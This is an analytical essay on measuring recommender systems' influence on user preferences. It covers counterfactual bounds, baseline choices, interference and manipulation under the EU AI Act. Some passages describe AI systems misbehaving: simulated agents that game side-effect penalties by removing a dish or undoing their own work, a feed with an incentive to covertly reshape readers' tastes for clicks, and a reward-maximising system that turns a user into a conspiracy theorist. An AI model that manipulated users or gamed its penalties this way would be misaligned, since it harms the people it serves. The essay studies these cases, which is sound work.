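### Keeping every model that fits the record

Haugh and Singal (2022) don't assume a particular connection between the two kinds of luck in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, and instead calculate the range of possible answers. Their example is a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for regular scans. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid.

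Their model divides time into half-years. In each period, the patient is in one of seven conditions. Nobody observes the condition directly, but a scan gives a signal of it that may be wrong. They take as known the probabilities of starting in each condition, of getting each scan result in each condition, and of moving from one condition to another. They then infer which sequences of hidden conditions could have produced the patient's record, change the insurer's policy to full coverage, and work out whether she would have survived.

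The last stage depends on the joint probabilities of a patient's outcomes with and without coverage, which cannot be determined from any data. This is the same overlap problem, repeated in every period. Haugh and Singal therefore treat the joint probabilities as unknowns and use a program to find the largest and smallest values of PN consistent with the known probabilities.

They tried this on two patient records. In the first, the patient had a clear scan, then no scans, and then died. PN was above 0.85 for histories of four to ten periods, with upper and lower bounds within about ten points of each other. The second record was the same except that a late scan found invasive cancer, and the patient died despite treatment. For this record, the lower bounds were close to zero and the range was wide.

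The final half-year largely explains the contrast. Undiagnosed invasive cancer kills about 15% of patients in that time, and treated invasive cancer kills about 1%. So at least 14 of every 15 patients who die untreated, or about 93%, would have survived that half-year with treatment. Because so few treated patients die, one who does probably had an aggressive cancer, and earlier scans might not have saved her. A simulation that did not use the records would give both patients a PN close to 1, because few people die of breast cancer within five years.

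For a news feed, the hidden condition would be a reader's taste, the signal what she opens, and the policy the slates of articles the feed shows her. If she moved towards commentary when few similar readers did, she may have been moving that way regardless of the feed. Bounds that use her own record would take this into account.

### Two assumptions about luck

Many studies of such models get a single answer by assuming counterfactual stability: a person's outcome doesn't switch to an alternative under a different policy if that policy makes the actual outcome more likely relative to the alternative. In the feed example, removing the feed raises the share of users who prefer plain reporting from 30% to 50%, so anyone who prefers plain reporting with the feed would also prefer it without. For a yes-or-no preference, stability for all users is the same as monotone treatment response in whichever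 direction the average moved. Stability therefore gives a PN of 0.29, and it fails for a personalised feed for the same reasons as monotone treatment response.

With more than two outcomes, stability can also allow a treatment that improves the overall odds to harm a patient, which it seems designed to rule out. Haugh and Singal give an example in which a treatment leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, lowers the chance of a middle outcome from 30% to 20%, and raises the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 60%. Stability allows a patient who had the middle outcome without treatment to have the bad one with it.

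Researchers usually apply stability by choosing one model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model. Haugh and Singal show that other models also satisfy it and give different answers. For the patient who died undiagnosed, imposing stability reduced the gap between the bounds from about ten points to five. Assuming instead that better care never leads to a worse outcome reduced it to about one point. That second assumption is often easy to defend in medicine, but it is much harder to define "better" slates or to show that they never move a user's taste the wrong way.

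The original program ran out of memory on histories longer than ten periods, but a reformulated version gave good approximations for a hundred periods in a few hours.

### A formula for tastes that are on record

The calculation becomes much simpler if the state is observed at each step, as in the Markov decision processes introduced earlier. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the search with formulas. Let p be the probability of the step that actually happened, and r the probability of some other outcome under a different action. Without further assumptions, the probability that this person would have had the other outcome is between

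max(0, r − (1 − p))/p and min(1, r/p).

For a reader who prefers commentary with the feed, p is 0.70. The other outcome is plain reporting without the feed, so r is 0.50, and the range is again [0.29, 0.71].

Lally and colleagues worry that such ranges soon become useless over many steps, so they add two assumptions about each observed step, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under a different action, and that a possible outcome that did not occur can't become more likely. Without the feed, half of all users would prefer commentary. Under monotonicity, a reader who prefers it with the feed must therefore have at least a 50% chance of preferring it without the feed. Her PN is then in [0.29, 0.50], the same range we got by assuming that tastes with and without the feed are not negatively related.

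They tested the method on two navigation puzzles, a model of sepsis treatment and an aircraft control problem. In the more predictable version of one puzzle, the bounds without assumptions were 0.10 wide on average. In a less predictable version they were 0.65 wide, and the assumptions reduced this only to 0.55. Tastes are probably more like the less predictable version, since people with similar histories often like different things.

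Even this method requires exact probabilities, which researchers usually have to estimate. In an October follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) allow each probability to lie anywhere in an interval. They take the widest bounds over all combinations of probabilities the intervals permit, and prove that their formulas are exact in all but one case, where the bounds may be too wide. If an experiment on the feed measured the 70% and the 50% only to within three percentage points, the range for PN without further assumptions would grow from [0.29, 0.71] to [0.21, 0.79].

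The follow-up also looks for the fewest actions that would have had to change to produce a different outcome, whichever of the remaining models is true. For a feed, this would mean finding the fewest slates that a company would have had to change for a reader to keep the taste she had in January.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it takes as known | What the paper tested it on |
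|---|---|---|
| Kallus | Preferences with and without the system for each kind of user, from an experiment or a comparison free of hidden self-selection | Simulations and career counselling for the unemployed in France |
| Carroll and colleagues | How people choose from a slate, with varied slates in the log | Simulated users |
| Haugh and Singal | All probabilities of moving between hidden states, and of each signal | A breast cancer model based on medical data |
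| Lally and colleagues | The state at every step, and the probability of each change under each action (the follow-up needs only a range) | Puzzles, sepsis treatment and aircraft control |

None of these papers applies its method to the recorded preferences of real people. Doctors have long records of how breast cancer develops with and without treatment. Equivalent records of tastes would give the probability that a reader with a given history comes to prefer commentary in the next month, with and without the feed.

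Estimating the second of these probabilities is the baseline problem again. The intervals in the October method could in principle cover this uncertainty as well as sampling error, because the formulas don't depend on why a probability is uncertain. But the paid offer to leave narrows the users' baseline only to between 33% and 67%. With that interval and an exact 70%, the formula puts the chance that the feed is responsible for one reader's taste in a single month between 5% and 95%. Using the separate figures for leavers and stayers, as in the earlier table, narrows this only to between 14% and 86%.

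## Which absence of the system is meant

All the methods so far treat "without the feed" as a single condition, but the phrase could refer to several. Suppose researchers have measured exactly what users would prefer under four of these conditions. The figures are invented, and as before, 70% of users prefer commentary when they have the feed.

| What "without the feed" means | Users who would prefer commentary | Average shift |
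|---|---|---|
| Their taste stays as it was when they signed up | 45% | +0.25 |
| The company withholds the feed from them (a holdout) | 50% | +0.20 |
| They get slates of articles picked at random | 58% | +0.12 |
| They read a rival company's feed | 72% | −0.02 |

The feed has moved its users 20 points towards commentary compared with the holdout, but two points away from it compared with the rival feed. The table already assumes perfect data, so more research can't settle which figure is right, and someone has to decide which comparison they want.

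### When a counterfactual has a definite meaning

Statisticians usually assume that each person has only one potential outcome under each condition. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* splits this "stable unit treatment value assumption" into two parts: the outcome must not depend on how the person came to be in the condition, or on which condition other people are in. The first part fails if "no feed" comes in versions that lead to different tastes. Y(0) has a definite value only if Y(0, k) is the same for every version k of "no feed".

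*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding as an example. Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also give their babies other food. A baby's weight at three months therefore depends on more than whether the mother started.

In medicine, the untreated condition is often simpler than the treated one. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that donated livers differ in quality, but treats going without a transplant as having only one version. With a news feed, the condition without the system is the more complicated one. The company has a record of what its feed showed each reader, but a reader without the feed could be doing almost anything.

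*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, citing the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán, requires only that differences between versions don't meaningfully change the effect. A reader's taste for commentary probably doesn't depend on whether she lacks the feed because of a coin toss or a software fault, but it may depend on whether she reads a rival feed instead. A description of "without the feed" is precise enough when the details it leaves open don't affect the outcome. Data can help to check this. If all four baselines in the table had been 50%, for example, nobody would need to choose between them.

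A condition can be well defined even if nobody could bring it about. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, report that VanderWeele and his co-authors require only that interventions be well defined, not that they be humanly feasible. They reply that it is unclear what an intervention is, or what makes one well defined. This is a difficulty for preferences. We can describe what stopping a company from launching its feed would have involved, even though we can't go back and do it. A reader's "natural" development is harder to describe, because we would have to say which friends, newspapers and apps are part of it.

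### Preferences frozen at the start

The simplest baseline is the user's taste at sign-up, which needs only one survey and no model of how tastes develop. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use it, though they call it "very crude". *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests it for cases where designers can record the starting point and expect little change.

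However, this repeats the before-and-after comparison, which counts drift as influence. In the example, the holdout group moved from 45% to 50% without the feed, so five of the 25 percentage points are drift.

This baseline also causes trouble when engineers train a system to stay close to it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) study penalties that discourage AI agents from disrupting their surroundings. In one of their simulations, an agent crosses a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. If the penalty compares the present with the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change.

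A recommender with a similar penalty might hide opinion pieces from a reader who had become curious about them during an election. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static either. Their 2024 paper gives the example of a therapy chatbot that follows a user's initial preferences and so encourages unhealthy thought patterns he would have come to question.

### Doing nothing

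Under an inaction baseline, only the system stops acting and the rest of the world continues as usual. Krakovna and colleagues mention two ways to define this. Either the system was never turned on, or it is running but always chooses an action that has no effect. The two are nearly the same for a robot, but for a feed the first might mean that the app doesn't exist and the second that it opens on a blank page, which could annoy readers enough that they go elsewhere.

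We also need to define the holdout in the example. We can stipulate that its members keep the company's app with the feed switched off and that none of them joins a rival.

This baseline doesn't count drift as influence, and a holdout can measure it directly. As a training target, though, it has a flaw that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an AI tutor that had led a pupil to enjoy French novels might be able to reduce its penalty by putting her off them again.

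Their solution is a stepwise baseline, which compares the current situation with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change then counts only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. To include delayed effects, they also compare how the two situations would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

For preferences, the stepwise baseline is close to Y(stop), the taste a person would have after leaving, rather than Y(never). This baseline is adequate for checking July's slates, but it does not count any lasting taste the feed created in earlier months as an effect of the feed.

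Even a precise definition of inaction doesn't determine a single outcome. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing side effects, is chaotic enough that the same starting point can develop in many ways without the agent, so its baseline is a distribution of outcomes. Similarly, with the feed switched off, a reader might or might not meet a colleague who recommends a columnist. The holdout's 50% averages over such chance events, so they are not part of the disagreement about which condition to use.

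### Random slates and natural preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) also propose a baseline called natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if a user could directly access and process all content and had full control over how her preferences developed. No such user exists, so they substitute a user who sees random slates of items, which at least removes the recommender's power to choose her content.

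Random slates may be a poor substitute for full access, however. A reader with full access who likes commentary could read nothing else, while random slates would keep offering her sport. They also depend on the pool of articles. If two-thirds of the company's articles are opinion pieces, so are two-thirds of an average random slate, and reading so many of them might itself create a taste for commentary. This could explain why random slates give a baseline of 58% and the holdout only 50%:

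0.70 − 0.50 = (0.70 − 0.58) + (0.58 − 0.50)

On this explanation, 12 points come from how the feed selects articles and 8 from reading this company's articles at all. A critic of the algorithm might care only about the 12 points, but a critic of the company would want to count all 20.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the choice of baseline can reverse a result. When the recommender was trained on the simulated users with a penalty for shifting preferences, its choices were worth 0.71 more to users than they would have been under the random-slate preferences, but 0.93 less than under users' initial preferences. Without the penalty, the difference is large and positive with either baseline (8.58 or 7.57). The penalty gave both baselines equal weight, which the researchers describe as hedging their bets.

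Farquhar and colleagues also need a baseline, but for a different purpose. They want to reward a system for its results without rewarding it for changing users' preferences. When calculating the reward, they replace the user's actual preferences with a stand-in, which can come from one of three sources:

- *Policy baseline:* the preferences the user would develop under a policy the designers trust.
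- *State baseline:* the preferences that follow from an assumed rule about how tastes change by themselves.
- *Fixed state:* the preferences the user started with.

They tested all three stand-ins in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Random recommendations served as the trusted policy. All three reduced the change in users' preferences by similar amounts, the policy baseline slightly more than the others. Preferences drifted even when every recommendation was random, so in this simulation a random slate replaces one influence on users with another.

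The choice of baseline matters when researchers measure a shift in preferences, because a baseline that is ten points too high makes the result ten points too low. An inaccurate baseline can still work in training, since any baseline that the system can't affect removes the system's incentive to change preferences.

The method also depends heavily on simulation. It requires predicting how a user would respond to the slates she actually gets if her tastes had developed under the baseline policy instead. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step. The effects can be identified with further assumptions, and in some cases milder assumptions could give bounds.

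### A chronological feed or an earlier version

Research on "algorithmic amplification" faces the same problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines amplification as the extra reach content gets relative to "some other neutral baseline". In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) list comparison with a baseline algorithm as only one of three common meanings of the word, along with simply distributing content and a lack of user agency. They consider the term too ambiguous for use in law.

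Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that a reverse chronological feed may be the most common baseline in practice, but note that people disagree about which baseline is most appropriate. A chronological feed has the advantage of being a real product that a regulator could require. But sorting by time is also an algorithm, and it favours accounts that post often. As the experiment on X showed, a chronological feed can also keep displaying posts from accounts people followed because of the old algorithm.

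A company might instead compare its feed with last year's version. This is useful for deciding whether to release an update, but it can hide a large total influence. Suppose a company releases ten updates in turn, and each raises the share of users who prefer commentary by two points. If v₀ is the original version and v₁₀ the latest,

E[Y(v₁₀)] − E[Y(v₀)] = the sum of E[Y(v_j)] − E[Y(v_{j−1})] for j = 1 to 10 = 0.20.

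If the company's alarm is set at five points, it will never go off, although the updates have moved users by 20 points in total. That total also leaves out whatever influence the original version had.

### What the user would really have turned to

If the feed had never existed, many of its users would have read something else. We should compare the feed with that alternative to find out what difference this particular feed made to them. In the example, everyone would have joined the rival feed, so the company can truthfully say that its users like commentary slightly less than they would have if its feed had never launched.

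This baseline measures what one product adds to the existing market, so it misses any influence that all the products share. If 70% of users would prefer commentary with either company's feed, each company can report a shift of zero, even though only 50% would prefer commentary with neither feed.

Finding the substitute is difficult too, because people may not know what they would have used. Suppose half the users would have joined the rival and the other half would have used no feed. If the two halves have the same average taste under each condition, the baseline is

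0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.61,

and the shift is nine points. This mixture has a definite meaning because its weights describe what users would have done. A plain average of the four baselines in the table has no such meaning. It gives a shift of about 14 points, but no one would have spent a quarter of their time with frozen preferences.

If half the members of a holdout join the rival feed, as people paid to leave might, the measured baseline will also be about 61% rather than 50%. Researchers therefore need to record what holdout users read instead.

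### A world in which nobody has the feed

A holdout user still hears from people who have the feed. Her friends may repeat columnists' arguments at dinner, and newspapers may commission more columns because the feed promotes them. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, and it violates the stable unit treatment value assumption. If everyone's use can affect everyone's taste, a person in a population of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰ potential outcomes, one for each pattern of who has the feed, instead of two.

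To simplify, suppose that only the share of other people who use the feed matters. Let d be 1 if a user has the feed and 0 if she doesn't, and let g be the share of people around her who have it. Suppose the average taste of the 60 users follows the invented rule

E[Y(d, g)] = 0.38 + 0.20d + 0.20g.

At present, g is 0.60, so 70% of users prefer commentary. If the company takes the feed away from a few of them, g hardly changes, and 50% of those few prefer commentary. If nobody has the feed, g is zero and the baseline is 38%. The feed's total influence on its users is 32 points, and the holdout does not measure the 12 points that reach them through other people.

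Interference can also make the holdout overstate the influence. For example, hearing friends quote columnists might put people off commentary. If the rule is 0.56 + 0.20d − 0.10g, the figure is again 70% with the feed and 50% in the holdout, but it is 56% in a world without the feed. The feed's influence is therefore 14 points, while the comparison with the holdout gives 20.

Even a perfect holdout therefore measures only what happens when a few users lose access. Without an assumption about interference, it places no limits on the baseline in a world without the feed, so the shift could be anywhere in the worst-case range [−0.30, 0.70]. If we assume that other people's use never lowers the average taste for commentary, that baseline is at most 50%, so the shift is in [0.20, 0.70].

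Making the holdout larger doesn't solve the problem if researchers still compare people with and without the feed in the same place. Under the first rule, reducing g to 0.30 lowers the two groups' percentages to 64% and 44%, which are still 20 points apart. Researchers could learn more by varying the share of people who have the feed from town to town. Holdout users in a town where 60% have the feed would differ by six points from those in a town where 30% have it. Extending that trend to zero gives the correct baseline of 38%, but only because the invented rule is a straight line. Withdrawing the feed from an entire town would be more direct, although its residents would still talk to people elsewhere and read national newspapers.

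### One interval for each baseline, or one for all of them

Real studies would measure each baseline only approximately. Suppose the 45% comes from a complete survey at sign-up, while the holdout figure may be off by three points, the random-slate figure by four and the rival-feed figure by six.

| Baseline | Range for the baseline | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preferences | 45% | 0.25 |
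| Holdout | 47% to 53% | [0.17, 0.23] |
| Random slates | 54% to 62% | [0.08, 0.16] |
| Rival feed | 66% to 78% | [−0.08, 0.04] |
| One interval over all four | 45% to 78% | [−0.08, 0.25] |

Compared with the holdout, the feed clearly moved its users towards commentary, but the last row could be misread as leaving this unknown. The row's interval also includes a shift of six points, which is impossible under any of the four baselines. Better measurement would shrink the separate intervals to single values, but the combined interval would never be narrower than [−0.02, 0.25], because each baseline poses a different question.

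Separate intervals let people use the one that fits their decision. An engineer considering replacing the ranking algorithm with random selection needs the random-slate row. A user who would switch to the rival needs something close to the last baseline, though her current taste may persist after she leaves. A regulator considering a ban on all such feeds can't rely on any of the four rows, because a ban would also change what everyone else reads.

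Researchers should choose the baseline before they see the results. Otherwise, a company could pick the rival feed as its baseline and report almost no influence, while a critic could pick frozen preferences and report an influence of 25 points.

A combined interval is still useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. Without the rival feed, the combined interval is [0.08, 0.25], so the feed moved users towards commentary under each of the other three baselines. Anyone who disputes that direction would have to argue either that the rival feed is the right comparison or that none of the four baselines is.

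## When a shift counts as manipulation

Researchers could agree on a baseline, measure the shift exactly, and still disagree about whether the feed had manipulated anyone. A piano teacher who gives a pupil a taste for Bach shifts the pupil's preferences, but few people would call that manipulation.

On what we can call the outcome view, a person is manipulated only if they end up with preferences they would not otherwise have had. Anyone who accuses a feed of manipulation is then also making a claim about what the person would have preferred without it. On the means view, manipulation depends on how the influence works, for example whether it is hidden or bypasses the person's reasoning. A shift in preferences is then neither necessary nor sufficient, because hidden influence can be manipulative even when it fails to change what someone wants, and open argument can change it without being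 manipulative.

### The counterfactual in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act combines the two views by setting conditions on both means and outcomes. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must work by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

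The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the European Commission interprets this wording. They are not binding, and the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

One passage of the guidelines compares what people did with what they would have done without the manipulative technique, while another, on deceptive techniques, compares it with what they would have done without the AI system or the deceptive content. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the feed puts misleading headlines on opinion pieces. With the feed, 70% of users prefer commentary. With the same feed and honest headlines, 64% would (another invented figure), and without the feed, 50% would. The technique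 then accounts for 6 points and the whole system for 20. The 6 points seem closer to what the Act is about, but the company would have to randomise the headlines to measure them, because a holdout from the whole feed wouldn't reveal them.

Following EU consumer law, the European Commission considers it enough that a system is likely to change people's decisions or capable of doing so, as long as there is a "plausible" causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. Authorities don't have to prove that it has already changed anyone's decision. They normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, and consumer law doesn't require them to show that a particular percentage of people would have reacted. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider specific individuals instead. They should disregard distortion and harm from outside factors that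 the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, presumably including drift caused by an unexpected event.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for the prohibitions, and that people can now use a tool to report suspected breaches. No authority seems to have published a decision under Article 5(1)(a) yet, so it is unclear how much evidence about the baseline an authority would require.

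An authority can apply two newer prohibitions without asking what any user would otherwise have done. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks these rules if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. An authority can check this by examining the system.

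### Which probability the test asks for

Coming to prefer commentary is not a decision and is hardly a significant harm, so to apply the Act to the feed, suppose instead that its columnists promote a worthless investment course. Suppose also that an ideal experiment finds that 70% of users buy the course with the feed and 50% would buy it without. The Act's wording could then refer to any of several probabilities.

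| Question | People it concerns | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Would this buyer not have bought the course without the feed? | The 70 in 100 who buy it with the feed | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Would the feed lead this person to buy it? | The 50 in 100 who would not buy it without the feed | 0.40 to 1 |
| Does this user buy it only because of the feed? | All users | 0.20 to 0.50 |

In each row, the feed moved the same 20 to 50 users towards buying, and only the group they are divided by changes.

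A buyer who sues after losing money needs the probability in the top row, the probability of necessity. If the court asks whether the feed was more likely than not responsible, this probability must exceed 0.50, but the interval [0.29, 0.71] includes values on both sides of 0.50. The lower end, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, exceeds 0.50 only if the decision is more than twice as common with the system as without it. If 70% buy with the system, fewer than 35% would have to buy without it.

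More detailed data could weaken her case. If purchases followed the earlier figures on reading habits, the interval for someone who had often read opinion pieces would be [0.39, 0.48], and her claim would fail. Other buyers' claims would remain undecided.

An authority that wants to stop the system before more people lose money needs to prove less. The share of users who move towards a decision is at least as large as the average shift, because any movement the other way lowers the average. The paid offer put the average shift between 3 and 37 points. If the same bounds applied to purchases, the feed would have caused at least 3 in 100 users to buy, or 30,000 people if a million use it. That seems enough to show that the feed can change decisions, but not that it does so by a prohibited technique.

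Worst-case bounds could not show this, since they include zero. The Commission asks for sufficient indication of a likely effect, based on scientific knowledge and available information about the system's real-life impact, but it sets no numerical threshold. If "plausible" meant only that the data don't rule out an effect, almost every system would meet the condition.

### Defining manipulation by its means

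*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews how philosophers and AI researchers have defined manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whom it cites, describes accounts that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They see covertness as the main difference between manipulation and both persuasion and coercion. These accounts are about how the influence works, although "influencing" someone's decisions may imply that the influence had some effect.

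For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues sort the possible criteria into four:

- *Incentive:* the system earns more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological states.
- *Intent:* we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- *Covertness:* people are to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
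- *Harm:* the influence is bad for them.

Researchers can look for an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what during training. Suppose the feed earns reward from clicks, its slates affect readers' tastes, and those tastes affect later clicks. The diagram then has a path from slates to reward through readers' tastes, so the feed has an incentive to change them. Finding this path requires no data on the baseline. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and one with random settings could in principle manipulate people by chance.

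The intent criterion is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. One possible test is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts. If engineers block one way of influencing readers and the feed starts using another, the influence looks planned. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. But without the criterion, the definition would include a recommender that uses a covert and harmful tactic once while exploring and never repeats it.

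The Commission does not require that any human intended the manipulation, and it notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. But a technique does not count as purposefully manipulative if the behaviour is incidental and the company has taken appropriate precautions.

Covertness is also hard to define. Readers may know that an algorithm chooses their articles but not what it optimises, and it is unclear which of these they must be unaware of for the influence to be covert. Asking readers whether they noticed the feed steering them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues still think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and as coercion if they do not.

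The Act is broader because, according to the Commission, it also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the draft Act, likewise accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Defining manipulation to include harm makes the baseline necessary again. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Using this definition requires knowing what would have happened otherwise and judging whether that would have been better. For instance, if readers would have become more polarised without the feed, people may disagree about whether preventing this was good for them.

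Researchers may also define manipulation by its means and then measure it by its outcome. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. However, it measures how far users' beliefs shift to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation protects them. This measure is sensible for comparing interfaces, but it would miss covert steering that left beliefs unchanged.

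### Honest information, failed pushes and rival systems

Suppose the feed openly offers readers a short course on how columnists build an argument, and many who take it come to enjoy commentary when they otherwise would not have. Some researchers have treated any significant change in preference as manipulation, so they would have to object to this course. The outcome view avoids this result if a shift is only one of several requirements for manipulation, as it is in the Act. The course is not objectionable on the means view.

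Honesty takes more than true statements, though, because a person can manipulate someone without lying. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend from flying and tells her about real, recent plane crashes. The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted that accurate information can mislead consumers if a company presents it in a distorting way.

Suppose the feed secretly shows anxious readers frightening columns to influence what they buy, and the readers ignore them. Nobody's decisions or preferences change, so on the outcome view this is at most attempted manipulation. On the means view, the method is as objectionable as if it had worked, even though it did less damage. The Commission's reading of the Act is closer to the means view here. An objective of distorting behaviour can be enough without any actual effect, provided significant harm is reasonably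 likely.

An experiment that finds no shift doesn't clear the company, because the same push might work on other readers or in a year when people have more to worry about. Good evidence that it never works on anyone would count in the company's favour, since such a push is unlikely to cause significant harm.

The case is harder when a rival system would have shifted the user anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption. If two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, we say the first person broke it, even though the second stone would have broken it otherwise. A reader who came to like commentary through this feed, but would otherwise have come to like it through the rival's, is in a similar position.

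With the rival feed as the baseline, 72% of users would prefer commentary anyway. For a user who likes commentary, the probability that the feed is responsible for that taste is then at most 0.28/0.70, or 0.40, and it may be zero. If a court required more than 0.50, no user could win on these figures. If the rival's users are similar, the probability for them is at most 0.30/0.72, or 0.42, so each company could defeat its users' claims by using the other's feed as the baseline.

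Comparing the feed with a world that has neither product solves this if the complaint is about the whole industry. To blame one company, we could also look at what actually happened. The log shows which slates the reader saw, and the rival's slates were not among them. (The log alone doesn't show that those slates changed her taste. We still need a baseline without either feed for that.)

On the means view, the rival doesn't affect whether the company did wrong, because deceiving someone is not excusable just because a competitor would have done it too. The rival could still affect compensation, since the user might have suffered the same loss anyway. Read literally, Article 5(1)(a) might excuse the company, because the user would have made the same decision without its system. The Commission's emphasis on what a technique is capable of would probably prevent that.

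### One set of numbers, two stories

Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that we can judge a system's influence differently when the story changes, even if the mathematics stays the same. One of their stories is the earlier example of Bob, whom a system can either turn into a conspiracy theorist or leave alone.

The other is about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. The two stories have the same scores.

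| The person's current state | Score for doing nothing | Score for influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state, or Diana tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana energised | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob and Diana each start in the first of these states, and the system maximises the total of the scores that each person gives at each step. Over three steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30. The system therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and gets Diana off the couch. If it instead maximises the score under their initial preferences, it influences neither of them.

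Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores can do both, because these are identical in the two stories. The induced shift is identical too, so measuring it more precisely would not help. Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, and assume only for the sake of argument that it is right.

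One objection is that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false or whether Bob and Diana understand what the system is doing. Carroll and colleagues agree that their result depends partly on the description being incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that nothing distinguishes the two cases. It also favours the means view, because the scores record how people evaluate the influence before and after it, but not how the influence works.

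A more cautious rule would allow the system to influence someone only if they would prefer the result to inaction in every state they could be in. For Bob and Diana, the rule allows only inaction, which keeps Bob safe but leaves Diana on the couch.

As the 2023 paper suggests, we could also ask users how they want to use a platform in future and, later, whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking afterwards doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Bob would approve of the change as readily as Diana would. Asking beforehand protects Bob, but helps Diana only if we ask on one of her energetic days.

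### When the interval crosses the threshold

A regulator may have to act before anyone settles these questions. Suppose it has found that the feed uses a covert technique and will order the company to withdraw the feed if the average shift exceeds 10 percentage points. This threshold, like the rest of the example, is invented.

The order is justified if the whole interval is above 0.10, as with the [0.13, 0.37] from the limit on drift, and not justified if the whole interval is below 0.10, as with the [−0.08, 0.04] from the comparison with the rival feed. The paid offer gave [0.03, 0.37], which includes values on both sides of 0.10, so the decision depends on the rule for intervals that cross the threshold.

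| Rule | What decides the case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must prove the shift is acceptable | The upper end, 0.37, is above 0.10 | Withdraw the feed |
| The accuser must prove the shift is excessive | The lower end, 0.03, is below 0.10 | Keep the feed |
| Minimax regret | The largest possible loss is 0.07 from withdrawing and 0.27 from keeping | Withdraw the feed |

With only worst-case bounds, the outcome nearly always depends on who bears the burden of proof. The lower bound on the shift is never above zero, so an accuser cannot prove that the shift exceeds 10 points. The upper bound is the share of users who now have the preference, so a developer can prove that the shift is acceptable only if that share is 10% or less.

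The burden of proof also affects who collects better data. If the developer has to prove its case, it has a reason to run a holdout from the start. If the burden falls on the accuser, the developer may prefer not to know whether its system manipulates users, and outsiders will struggle to find out. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that researchers rarely get access to proprietary recommenders, and that a company that demonstrated its own manipulation would probably suffer for it. This favors putting at least part of the burden on the developer. But regulators might then withdraw many harmless systems merely because their influence is hard to measure, and a small company may have too few users to narrow the bounds.

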